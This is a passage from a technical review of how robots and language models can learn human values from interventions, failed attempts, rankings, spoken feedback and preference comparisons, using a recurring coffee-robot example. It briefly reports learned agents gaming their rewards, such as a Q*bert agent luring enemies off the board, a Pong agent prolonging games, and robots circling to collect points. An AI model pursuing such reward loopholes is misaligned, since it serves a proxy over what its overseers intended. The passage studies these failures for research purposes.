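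If people react to single bad actions, the robot's actions should look worse at the moments when people take over. They looked about the same as at other moments. The difference was in how much progress the robot had made over the previous $k$ steps:

$$\text{progress} = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k})$$

$V(s)$ is the reference agent's estimate of how good a situation is, and it is higher when the robot is closer to finishing. This value had usually levelled off or fallen before a participant took over. This held for every participant and every task.

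This affects which actions a learner should treat as mistakes. If the arm gets stuck at step 30 and the person loses patience at step 50, the action at step 50 may have been reasonable. Spencer and colleagues roughly allow for this delay by labelling a stretch of behaviour before the takeover as bad.

Even so, stalled progress was a weak predictor. On held-out data, a rule based on progress caught 61% of the moments when people were intervening, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions. A rule based on single bad actions caught 45%, and 11% of its flags were correct, compared with 8% for random guesses. The paper also describes participants as stepping in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do so, the finding partly reflects those instructions.

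A larger study, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), seems to point the other way. It analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, then removed one feature of the robot's motion at a time from its inputs. The predictions generally improved without the distance to the goal, but got worse for some groups of corrections without features such as the efficiency of the path or whether the arm was heading straight for the goal.

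The two findings are compatible, because distance describes where the robot is and progress describes how that has changed. The robots also failed in different ways. The simulated arm was still learning and often got stuck, while the arm with the coloured shapes moved smoothly along a planned path, sometimes towards the wrong hole. Someone watching the second arm would learn more from its direction than from waiting for it to stall. Both studies conclude that people respond to how the robot has behaved over time, which a model that considers only single moments leaves out.

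In research that uses simulated people, the model of when they intervene can change the results. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their performance with real supervisors. The ranking was the same with simulated supervisors who reacted to a lack of progress, but different with ones who reacted to bad actions. This is a reason to be cautious about comparisons of signals in which a simulated teacher decides when to step in.

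### Are the corrections any good?

Losey and O'Malley's model assumes only that a correction improves on what the robot was going to do. By the measure Teegavarapu and colleagues used, even this weak assumption often fails. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

They also compared interventions with demonstrations. For each action, they estimated how many steps the task would take afterwards and divided this by the number it would take after the best possible action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. In 83% of takeovers, the person made slower progress than the reference agent would have, and in 30%, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the person took over.

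The controls probably explain some of this. Participants steered with a SpaceMouse, a desktop device for moving objects in three dimensions, while watching two camera views. They also had to take over an arm that was already in an awkward position, whereas a demonstrator starts when ready. This is only a partial explanation, because the score compares each action with the best one available from the same position.

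The score also measures only how soon an action leads to success, because the reference agent was rewarded only for completing the task. Suppose a coffee robot could finish in 10 steps by going over the laptop, but its owner steers it onto a route that takes 25. The owner's action would score 2.5, worse than the average demonstration, even though it shows that the owner wants the robot to avoid the laptop, which is what a value learner needs to know.

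Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often used a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. The robot's strategy scored higher, but the participants may have had reasons for theirs. I suspect clumsiness explains more of the gap than such reasons do, because the simulated tasks contained little that people would want to protect. But the score can't distinguish a poor correction from one that expresses a preference the score doesn't measure.

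Their learning algorithm, also called Q-OIL, treats a correction as a suggestion. The robot gets a small bonus for doing what the person did, but the ordinary task reward determines whether it keeps the behaviour. The bonus can't count towards the value of the steps that led up to the intervention, or the robot would learn that getting stuck is good because help follows. As people intervene less often, the bonus matters less.

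In one test of Q-OIL on real robots, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of attempts with Q-OIL and in none with a method that copied corrections while learning from the task reward. A person controlled the robot for 18% of the training steps with Q-OIL, compared with 25% for the other method.

But Q-OIL requires that someone has already defined success. If a coffee robot is rewarded only for delivery, it may try the owner's detour and then tend to drop it, because the route over the laptop is quicker. The algorithm is therefore useful for teaching a robot how to do a task, but risky for finding out what its owner wants to avoid.

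### What timing reveals about the goal

Wang and Fitzgerald treat the timing of a correction and the change it makes as separate evidence. They took 876 corrections from the experiment with 120 people and coloured shapes and turned each one into comparisons.

Their most successful version treats each moment leading up to the intervention as slightly less acceptable than the previous one. For the period after the intervention, the learner pairs 30 points on the corrected path with 30 points on the path the robot had planned, and treats the corrected point in each pair as better. They then tested what each set of comparisons was useful for.

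The model trained on behaviour before the intervention was best at predicting when the person would step in. In the tests used to choose between versions of the model, its predictions were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for a model trained on the point-by-point changes. Those changes were particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the shape to go. Shuffling the learned values made most of the models worse at predicting interventions, which again suggests that people respond to how behaviour develops over time.

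A model that combined both kinds of evidence did well at both tasks, including with people who weren't in its training data, but it wasn't significantly better at either task than a model using the best single kind of evidence. Every trip in the data ended in a correction, so the model had to predict only how soon someone would step in, not whether they would. A learner needs to predict whether someone will step in to interpret cases where nobody does.

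In a February 2026 study, Wang and colleagues used recordings from the same experiment to examine how early a robot could work out what someone was trying to do. When a person first grabs the gripper, the robot can observe where they take hold and which way they start to move it. Adding the time of the intervention to these observations improved the robot's guess about the goal, as long as the person stepped in during the first 90% of the planned path. A robot could use this guess to start helping before the person finishes the correction.

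Timing didn't help the robot learn more precise constraints on where the shape could go. People usually let go of the gripper very close to the right hole, so the point of release revealed almost everything about the goal. Many people also waited until the end of the path to intervene. When the researchers included these late corrections, adding the timing made even the early guesses worse. Timing might be more useful in a task where the end of a correction reveals less, such as steering a cup past several fragile objects.

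Besides the goal, a robot carrying coffee would need to know how much its owner minds the cup being near a laptop. How early the owner steps in is an unreliable sign of this. An owner who reacts when the cup is a metre away may care more than one who waits until it is ten centimetres away, but the second owner may have slower reactions, or may have expected the robot to turn.

### People correct competent robots more readily

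The robot's track record also affects when people intervene. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, each participant supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a shape into a hole of the same colour. The robot was set up to succeed on its own in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often, but it followed fixed plans and everyone received the full bonus.

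People were more likely to correct the competent robot unnecessarily and to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent one. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the competent robot and let more of its mistakes pass. People also reacted to smaller departures from the task when the competent robot moved efficiently or made its destination obvious.

This result doesn't fit the threshold model well. If people expect a competent robot to do well, the gap between their action and the robot's should look smaller, so they should intervene less. People may hold a competent robot to a higher standard, much as they punish a robot for doing worse than they expected. Or intervening may become more burdensome with repetition. The incompetent robot was going to fail 48 times out of 64 and the competent one only 16 times, so people supervising the incompetent one may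 have got tired or given up. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The study did find that people who put more physical effort into a correction made it more precise, as models of corrections usually assume. So a rough correction may come from someone who cares about the outcome but has little energy left.

Treating silence as approval is most dangerous when a robot is performing badly. Its owner may have given up correcting it, and it would then learn that its failures are acceptable. If the robot improves, the same owner may start correcting small faults they used to ignore, and the robot could wrongly infer that the owner's values have changed.

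## Experiments with failed attempts and explanations of failure

An intervention stops a robot before it finishes doing something wrong. Failed attempts that nobody interrupted are also evidence, and designers often have plenty of them because people fail while learning a task and robots fail frequently.

A failed run can be an honest attempt or a deliberate display. In an honest attempt, the owner might guide the arm towards the armchair, try to keep the cup clear of the laptop, misjudge the turn and carry the cup over the keyboard. Most of this run is still what the owner wanted, including the destination and the level cup. In a deliberate display, the owner steers the cup over the laptop to show the robot what not to do, but may not bother to get anything else right. With a failure explanation, such as "that was too close to the laptop", the owner can describe the mistake without having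 to act it out.

People can often tell what someone was trying to do from a botched attempt, but a learning algorithm needs a rule for this. In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2011) used failures to produce successful performances of two tasks, standing a foam block on its end and launching a ball into a basket. According to a later paper by Brown, Goo and colleagues, a related method by Grollman and Billard required someone to sort the failures into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. Throws that land on both sides of a basket show roughly where the basket is, but an owner's failures with the laptop might all fall on the same side of the goal.

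### Matching successes and moving away from failures

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, proposed a more general rule. They started from a method that looks for a policy whose average feature values match those of successful demonstrations, and which is otherwise as random as possible. They then added a term that favours policies unlike the failures. As Osa and colleagues restate it, in slightly simplified notation, the learner solves

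$$\max_{\pi, w, z}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k w_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi^S] = \bar\phi^S \quad\text{and}\quad z = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi^F] - \bar\phi^F$$

$H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy $\pi$ is. The first constraint makes the policy's average features equal $\bar\phi^S$, the average in the successes. The gap $z_k$ is the policy's average for feature $k$ minus the average in the failures, and $w_k$ is the weight on that gap. The last term of the objective keeps the weights small. The best weights are $w_k = z_k/\lambda$, so a feature gets a penalty if the failures had more of it than the policy does.

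This rule can penalise something harmless. Say the owner's successful runs all started at the kitchen door, while the failed ones started in the hall, where the route leads past a fruit bowl. The owner doesn't care about the bowl. With made-up numbers and $\lambda = 1$:

| Feature (0 to 1) | Robot's policy, starting in the hall | Failed runs | Gap | Weight from failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the laptop | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
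| Nearness to the fruit bowl | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The bowl's penalty is nearly as large as the laptop's, only because the bowl was present during the failures. The error can also grow, because these weights make the robot steer clear of the bowl. The robot's nearness to the bowl might then fall to 0.1, which widens the gap and makes the weight −0.7.

The successes can't correct this, because none of them went near the bowl. A successful run from the hall that passed close to the bowl would help, since the policy would then have to match that run too. If the successes and failures all started from the same place, matching the successes would determine both averages, and the failures would change nothing. The failures therefore matter mainly in situations that the successes didn't cover, which is also where a mistake about a harmless feature is hardest to notice.

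An honest failed attempt is fairly safe to learn from in this way. It shares most of its features with a good run, so the gaps in those features are close to zero and the penalties fall on whatever differed. A sloppy display, in which the owner waves the cup over the laptop and then puts it down anywhere, differs from a good run in many ways. The formula penalises all of these differences because it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

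Shiarlis and colleagues found that their method converged faster and generalised better on simulated and real-robot data than one that used only successes, especially when there were few successes. This supports using failures to learn what to avoid, but the sizes of the penalties mean little because halving $\lambda$ doubles all of them, and the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ in steps during training so that it fits the successes first.

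The learner can also supply the failures. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), a person gives one or two complete demonstrations and marks stages in them, such as the point where a car must turn to enter a parking space. The learner tries each stage, and the person demonstrates again only where it struggles. The learner's failed attempts go into the same kind of formula. On path-planning tasks, the whole approach needed only a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did.

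More recent methods still reward a system for behaving unlike past failures. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train a network to measure how much an agent's behaviour differs from a set of failures, and use the result as a reward. *TW-CRL* (2025) criticises the 2016 method for not fully analysing patterns in the failures, and adds information about when events happened in each run. If the cup always passed the fruit bowl long before reaching the laptop, this timing might show that passing the bowl was not the mistake.

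### Ranking poor attempts

Sorting runs into successes and failures throws away information when every run is poor but some are worse than others. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) instead ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. It then uses the choice model to train a neural network to score each situation so that higher-ranked runs get higher totals. Twelve ranked runs give 66 comparisons, and the method gets thousands more by comparing short stretches of the runs.

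The learned reward function has to score the better runs higher, which rules out a function that scores everything zero. The robot can also improve on every example it has seen. If the owner's three clumsy runs pass 5, 10 and 20 centimetres from the laptop, and the owner ranks the more distant runs higher, the robot may infer that 40 centimetres would be better still. But the ranking doesn't show how much distance is enough, so the robot might take the cup through the hall.

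Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, using 12 runs per game from partly trained agents. Their system beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. In the eighth, Hero, it scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

Some of the high scores are weak evidence that the system had learned the right reward function. In Q\*bert, it averaged over 32,000 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that none of the demonstrations contained. Its learned reward function correlated poorly with the true score. In Pong, the system learned to favor long games that neither side clearly won. Among players who were all losing, the better ones probably lasted longer, so game length correlated with rank, just as the fruit bowl correlated with failure.

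The rankings in these tests came from the games' true scores. Brown and colleagues also had online workers watch pairs of runs and pick the better one. The workers' majority answers matched the true scores for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the system still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. This is encouraging for household robots, since nobody will rank their runs perfectly. But the workers had read a description of each game's goal, so they were judging skill at a task someone else had set rather than what they wanted to avoid.

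### Learning without a good demonstrator

Sometimes nobody can rank the demonstrators. One friend might protect the laptop but spill coffee on the rug, while another never spills but ignores the laptop. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask instead for a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, which is a limit on their technical regret:

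$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

$J_R(\pi)$ is the average total reward of policy $\pi$ under the reward function $R$, and $\epsilon_k$ is the limit for demonstrator $k$. The feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies this inequality for all demonstrators.

In the example from the first section, the direct route over the laptop scored $-2 - w$ and the detour scored $-3$. If a careful friend takes the detour, and the robot's designer knows that this friend's choices are always within half a point of the best, then $w$ is at least 0.5. If a careless friend goes over the laptop, and the designer knows that this mistake loses at most 4 points compared with the best route, then $w$ is at most 5, because a larger $w$ would make the loss greater than 4 points.

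The careless friend therefore gives an upper bound on $w$, which a push doesn't. But that bound depends on the designer's claim that the mistake lost at most 4 points, and the designer could hardly know this without some idea of how much the owner minds.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the feasible set, and that the set can get close to the right one even if no demonstrator is good. This requires the demonstrators to fail in sufficiently different ways, with limits tight enough that every badly wrong reward function breaks at least one limit. The set still contains unhelpful functions, including one that scores everything the same. The learner therefore picks the function that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline, such as random behaviour.

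In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how much lower the truly best behaviour scored under the learned reward function than the behaviour that function ranked highest. This shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty. With a standard method that tends to score frequent behaviour highly, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

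They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each simulated demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32% across different numbers of demonstrators, worse than guessing.

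These results show that bad examples can contain enough information to recover good behaviour. The results depend on the limits being correct, since a limit that is too tight excludes the real reward function. When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance, but an owner's household has no performance score to check.

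### When the learner's own errors are the failures

In work on language models, "failure" can mean something else. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to recover the reward function that a model learned during RLHF. They trained small language models to be less toxic. For each prompt, they paired an answer from the original model with one from the trained version and labelled the trained version's answer as preferred, which gave 20,000 pairs for each model.

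A failure here is a pair of answers that the learned reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. If the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the pair is not a failure, but it is if the scores are 1.1 and 1.0, or 0.4 and 0.9. The learner trains a second, corrective part of its reward function on the failures and requires a sharper distinction between the two answers. It starts with a broad definition of failure and narrows it during training. When toxicity labels are available, the learner can instead count an answer as a failure if its score contradicts the label.

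The approach classified comments more accurately than the standard method. On a separate test set of 10,000 comments, it correctly classified 1,001 that the standard method got wrong, and misclassified 457 that the standard method got right. Patel and colleagues then used the learned reward functions to train a fresh model. About 6% of its outputs were toxic when it was trained with the new approach's reward function, compared with 9% with the standard method's and 4% with the original reward.

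The results are less favourable on whether the learned scores resemble the true ones. For one of the two learning methods in the paper:

| How the learner finds failures | Classification score (F1, higher is better) | Distance from the true scores (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't look for them | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Its own wrong or close decisions | 0.802 | 0.822 |

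According to the paper's text, the version in the last row matches the true scores most closely, but the paper's figures show the opposite. A likely reason is that some decisions should be close. If one answer is only slightly ruder than another, forcing their scores apart exaggerates the difference. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat real ambiguity as error.

They also prove that adding stricter requirements for failures shrinks the set of feasible reward functions. Any extra requirement that rules out some reward functions does this, even a false one, so the proof doesn't show that the remaining reward functions are closer to the truth.

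Models generated the training pairs and an automatic toxicity classifier supplied the original reward, so the pairs don't record any person's failures or rejections. The study is good evidence that a learner's hard cases are useful for teaching it to sort acceptable text from unacceptable text, but it gives little reason to trust the result as a measure of how bad the unacceptable text is.

### Turning comments into weights

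The learners above have to infer what was wrong with a run, but a person could tell them directly. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021) let people comment freely while teaching and turned the comments into weights on features.

The method measures how positive or negative a comment is, then works out which features it is about. "Bad job" applies to everything in the preceding run, "You should have gone left" applies to the features of the suggested route, and "the laptop is bad" applies only to the laptop. The learner then uses ordinary regression to find the feature weights that best predict the sentiment.

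A made-up example shows why naming the feature helps. The robot carries the cup over the laptop and past the fruit bowl, and the owner says "that was bad", which scores −0.6. The learner can infer only that the two weights add up to about −0.6, so it gives each −0.3. Then the owner adds "going over the laptop was bad", which also scores −0.6 but applies only to the laptop. The laptop's weight must now be about −0.6 and the bowl's about 0. Without the second comment, more failed runs past both objects would have reinforced the mistaken weight on the bowl.

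Sumers and colleagues first recorded people teaching other people in a cooperative game, then had human teachers give live feedback to three artificial learners. The first learned directly from the sentiment of the teachers' comments. The second, a "pragmatic" version of the first, added assumptions about what speakers usually mean but leave unsaid. The third was a neural network trained to predict the rewards from the comments. Both sentiment-based learners did better than the network, and the pragmatic one performed nearly as well as human learners.

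This is direct evidence that people's ordinary remarks contain enough information to recover a simple reward function. But as in the experiments with pushes, the teachers were conveying values that the game had given them. Sentiment is also a doubtful measure of how much someone cares. If one owner calls a near miss "a disaster" and another calls a ruined keyboard "not ideal", a learner that takes their words at face value will conclude that the first cares more.

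### When the robot names the missing feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) reverse the roles by having the robot explain what it hasn't understood. They too imagine someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from run to run. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it.

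To represent this, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own $\beta$:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ is how reliably they attended to it. Only the product of the two affects behaviour, so someone who doesn't care ($\theta_i = 0$) and someone who wasn't paying attention ($\beta_i = 0$) produce the same demonstrations.

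The robot looks for features that vary a lot across the demonstrations. If the cup's tilt stays within a few degrees but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres, the robot tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. It then assumes the new demonstrations are informative about distance to the laptop and the old ones about the other features, and weights them accordingly.

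Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, each giving new demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task using what it had learned so far, so that people could see what was wrong. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and the experimenters made sure that it always named the right one.

The learned reward function improved by about 2% of the range between the worst and best test paths after the explanation, and got about 2% worse in each of the other conditions. But the robot used the special weighting only after an explanation. Without that weighting, the reward function also got about 2% worse in the explanation condition. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

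So the demonstrations alone were not clearly better. The robot was justified in interpreting them differently, though, because it had asked people to think about the laptop and could presume that they had. Most participants reported emphasising the named feature, and their runs varied more on the features that the robot hadn't mentioned, which supports this presumption. They didn't find the task any less work, and only five of the twelve preferred the explanation to the other conditions.

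The study doesn't test failure explanations from people, because participants never had to say what had gone wrong. Its second condition gives some reason to doubt such explanations, since participants who had watched the robot perform often emphasised a feature other than the one it had failed to learn. An owner who made the same mistake when explaining a failure would lead the robot to change something it was already doing right. But a single performance may not have made the fault obvious, and an owner who had just watched coffee drip into a keyboard would probably find the problem easier to name.

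Participants also knew the four things they were supposed to care about, because the experimenters listed them beforehand and again before each condition. At home, one of the most useful things a person could mention in an explanation is a feature that isn't on the robot's list, but the robot in this system can't ask about such a feature. In a simulation with extra objects on the table, a language model decided in advance which features a typical person would care about, and the robot ignored the rest, so it would never ask about a fruit bowl that mattered only to an unusual owner. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and propose adding people's own spoken or written feedback in future work.

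That feedback could also include how much a feature matters. The robot named a feature in its question but didn't ask about its importance, and participants could answer only by moving the arm. An owner who could reply freely might say, "Go through the hall if you have to, but keep coffee away from the laptop." The robot would then learn that avoiding the laptop is worth a thirty-metre detour, which puts a much higher lower bound on how bad it is to carry coffee near the laptop than another careful run around the table would.

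## Experiments on whether people judge outcomes or mistakes

When someone picks the better of two clips without explaining why, the learner has to assume what they were judging. RLHF usually assumes that people prefer the clip in which the robot collected more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead prefer the clip in which the robot departed less from the best available course. The difference matters for learning what people want to avoid. A robot carrying a cup of coffee toward a laptop hasn't lost any reward until it gets there, but it has already departed from the best course.

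### Two models of a comparison

The usual assumption is called the *partial return* model. It adds up the rewards $r$ within each clip $\sigma$ and turns the difference into the probability that a person prefers the first clip:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big)$$

Here $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which is the exponential choice model with two options and $\beta = 1$. If the totals are equal, the model predicts that people will split evenly.

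The *regret* model also considers what could happen after the clip ends. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best possible behaviour would collect from situation $s$ onwards. If nothing is left to chance, the technical regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

The first term is the most the robot could have earned from where it started. The bracket contains what it earned during the clip plus the most it could still earn afterwards. A clip without mistakes has a technical regret of zero. The model predicts preferences by putting technical regret into the same logistic formula, where lower regret is better.

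In the example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Suppose two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps.

| Clip | Best total from the start | Reward in the clip | Best total from the end | Technical regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |
| Heads towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |

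The first agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that people will have no preference. The regret model predicts that people will choose the second clip 98% of the time, which is much closer to how most people react.

Another of their examples compares a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher total reward so far because it hasn't hit anything, but its technical regret is much higher.

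The two models agree about complete runs that start in the same place, provided the environment has no randomness, because a complete run has no future left to consider. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore uses whole runs when simulating people's answers. But this makes it harder for a learner to work out which moment in a long run made it better or worse.

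### Good decisions with bad luck

When actions have uncertain outcomes, Knox and colleagues use a more general formula:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the average total reward from taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and then acting as well as possible. Because it is an average, a lucky outcome doesn't raise the value of a bad decision.

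Suppose the coffee robot loses 2 points for distance if it goes over the laptop and 3 if it goes around. Going over causes a spill 1% of the time, and a spill loses another 200 points. Going over therefore loses 4 points on average, so going around is the better decision.

| What happened | Total reward | Technical regret |
|---|---|---|
| Went over, no spill | −2 | 1 |
| Went over, spilled | −202 | 1 |
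| Went around | −3 | 0 |

Someone who judges by total reward will prefer the lucky pass to the detour, while someone who judges by technical regret will prefer the detour and see no difference between the lucky pass and the spill.

### The delivery van experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the trip. They also lost 1 point for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions presented the points as dollars.

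After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

Cross-entropy loss measured how well each model predicted people's answers. It is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people chose. Guessing scored 0.69, the partial return model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving people's answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for a loss of 0.62. The regret model predicted the answers best, but it left much of what people chose unexplained.

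Among pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, people's choices still depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened between the start and end of each clip. This is more direct evidence that people consider what a clip leads to.

The regret model also learned better reward functions from small amounts of data. With about 18 to 90 answers, it led to near-perfect driving more often than the partial return model did. With about 180 or more, both always led to near-perfect driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. These results include a second batch of answers that the researchers collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model led to worse driving than random moves.

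The regret model did well even though people couldn't always recognise the best route on the map, because bad driving was easy to spot. As in the robot experiments, though, participants were applying values the experimenters had just taught them.

### What unlimited answers would reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that people who judge by total reward may never reveal which behaviour is best, however many questions they answer. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is better only if the prize is greater than 10. But someone who compares outcomes without error will rank winning first, the safe option second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Someone who judges whether the choice was a mistake will rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe option if the prize is 11, and below it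 if the prize is 9.

The partial return model has another problem, even when people make errors. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the model predicts the same answers as before. In the grid where each step loses a point, this change would make each step earn a point, and the best plan would be to wander forever without reaching the goal.

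The regret model avoids these problems because technical regret is zero for clips that contain only best actions and positive for all others. If people compare every pair of clips often enough, the clips without mistakes rank highest. Any reward function that reproduces all their answers must rank the same clips highest, so it leads to the same best behaviour.

This guarantee doesn't cover how strongly owners disvalue something, because those who mind slightly and those who mind enormously can want the same short detour. It also depends on people actually judging by technical regret.

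### Mistaking regret for reward

Designers usually assume the partial return model. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people are actually judging mistakes. The learner then learns a score for each action that is roughly its technical regret with the sign reversed, and treats that score as a reward. In the grid example, a step towards the goal would score 0 and a step away would score −2, though the true reward for each is −1.

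If the scores are exact, the robot still behaves well. The best action in every situation scores 0 and everything else scores less, so the robot maximises its total by always choosing a best action. It can also learn faster, because each score already takes the future into account.

But learned scores are never exact, and small errors can add up. If the best actions score 0.1 instead of 0, a robot can earn 10 points by going in circles for 100 steps, which gives it a reason never to finish its task. If they score −0.1, the robot has a reason to finish quickly, even if badly.

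Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared a robot that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action at each moment. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which robot would do better from whether going in circles gained points and whether the best behaviour involved finishing. Adding clips that continued after the task ended, with no further reward, moved the best actions' scores closer to zero.

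The researchers conclude that confusing the two models usually does limited harm, which may explain why the partial return model has worked well in practice. They still warn against relying on the partial return model, because it can give a system an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

The confusion is more serious for a learner that has to estimate how much someone minds something. Suppose a pass over the laptop loses the owner 30 points, plus 2 for distance at one point per metre. If a three-metre detour is available, the technical regret of going over the laptop is 29. If a closed door makes a thirty-metre route through the hall the only alternative, the regret falls to 2. The owner cares equally about the laptop in both cases, but a learner that treated technical regret as the laptop's penalty would infer that the owner barely minded in the second.

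In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) avoid the confusion by using the regret model to train a policy directly, without learning a reward function. They used it on simulated robot arms, whereas earlier methods based on the regret model had worked only in simple grids. A policy is enough for a designer who only wants good behaviour, but it doesn't explicitly represent what the person would give up to avoid a particular harm.

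### Are chatbot raters judging mistakes?

In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) offers a similar explanation for why RLHF works with language models. Raters usually compare single responses, though a conversation may have many turns. Developers then train the model to give the response with the highest learned score, as if the conversation ended there.

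This is hard to justify if the score measures only immediate reward. Scoring only immediate reward sets the *discount factor*, the weight given to later rewards, to zero. Comparisons of single responses can't show whether zero is right, because the discount factor doesn't affect them under the partial return model.

The practice makes more sense if raters judge by technical regret. Suppose a user makes a vague request and the chatbot asks what they mean. The question doesn't help the user yet, but it may be the best way to continue. A rater who recognises this has already considered the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot only needs to choose the response with the highest score.

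Knox hypothesizes that raters judge by regret, and that engineers have been applying the regret model without knowing it. The success of RLHF can't confirm this, because the algorithm is the same whether preferences are interpreted as reflecting regret or partial return. The two interpretations lead to different algorithms only when raters compare exchanges with several responses. In that case, the partial return model with a discount factor of zero would give no weight to anything after the first response.

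*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that assumes the regret model. A small language model trained this way had a win rate of 60.1% on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, compared with 44.5% using direct preference optimization, a common training method, and 63.9% using a method that models people's aversion to losses. But the training preferences for this test were synthetic, and in a separate experiment on mathematics the researchers preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. The results show that the regret model can produce a good training method, but they are not evidence about how people judge.

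### What people think the agent could have done

Someone who judges a mistake needs some idea of what the agent could have done instead. *SP3O* (2026) criticises the regret model for assuming that people can estimate this.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a person's false belief can mislead a learner. Suppose someone wants a robot to quickly reach a treasure on the right side of a grid. They believe that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left, but the left side is a dead end. A learner that knows this, and assumes the person does too, will conclude that the person wants something on the left.

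Marklund and Van Roy instead suppose that people judge a clip by

$$\sum_{\sigma} r + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

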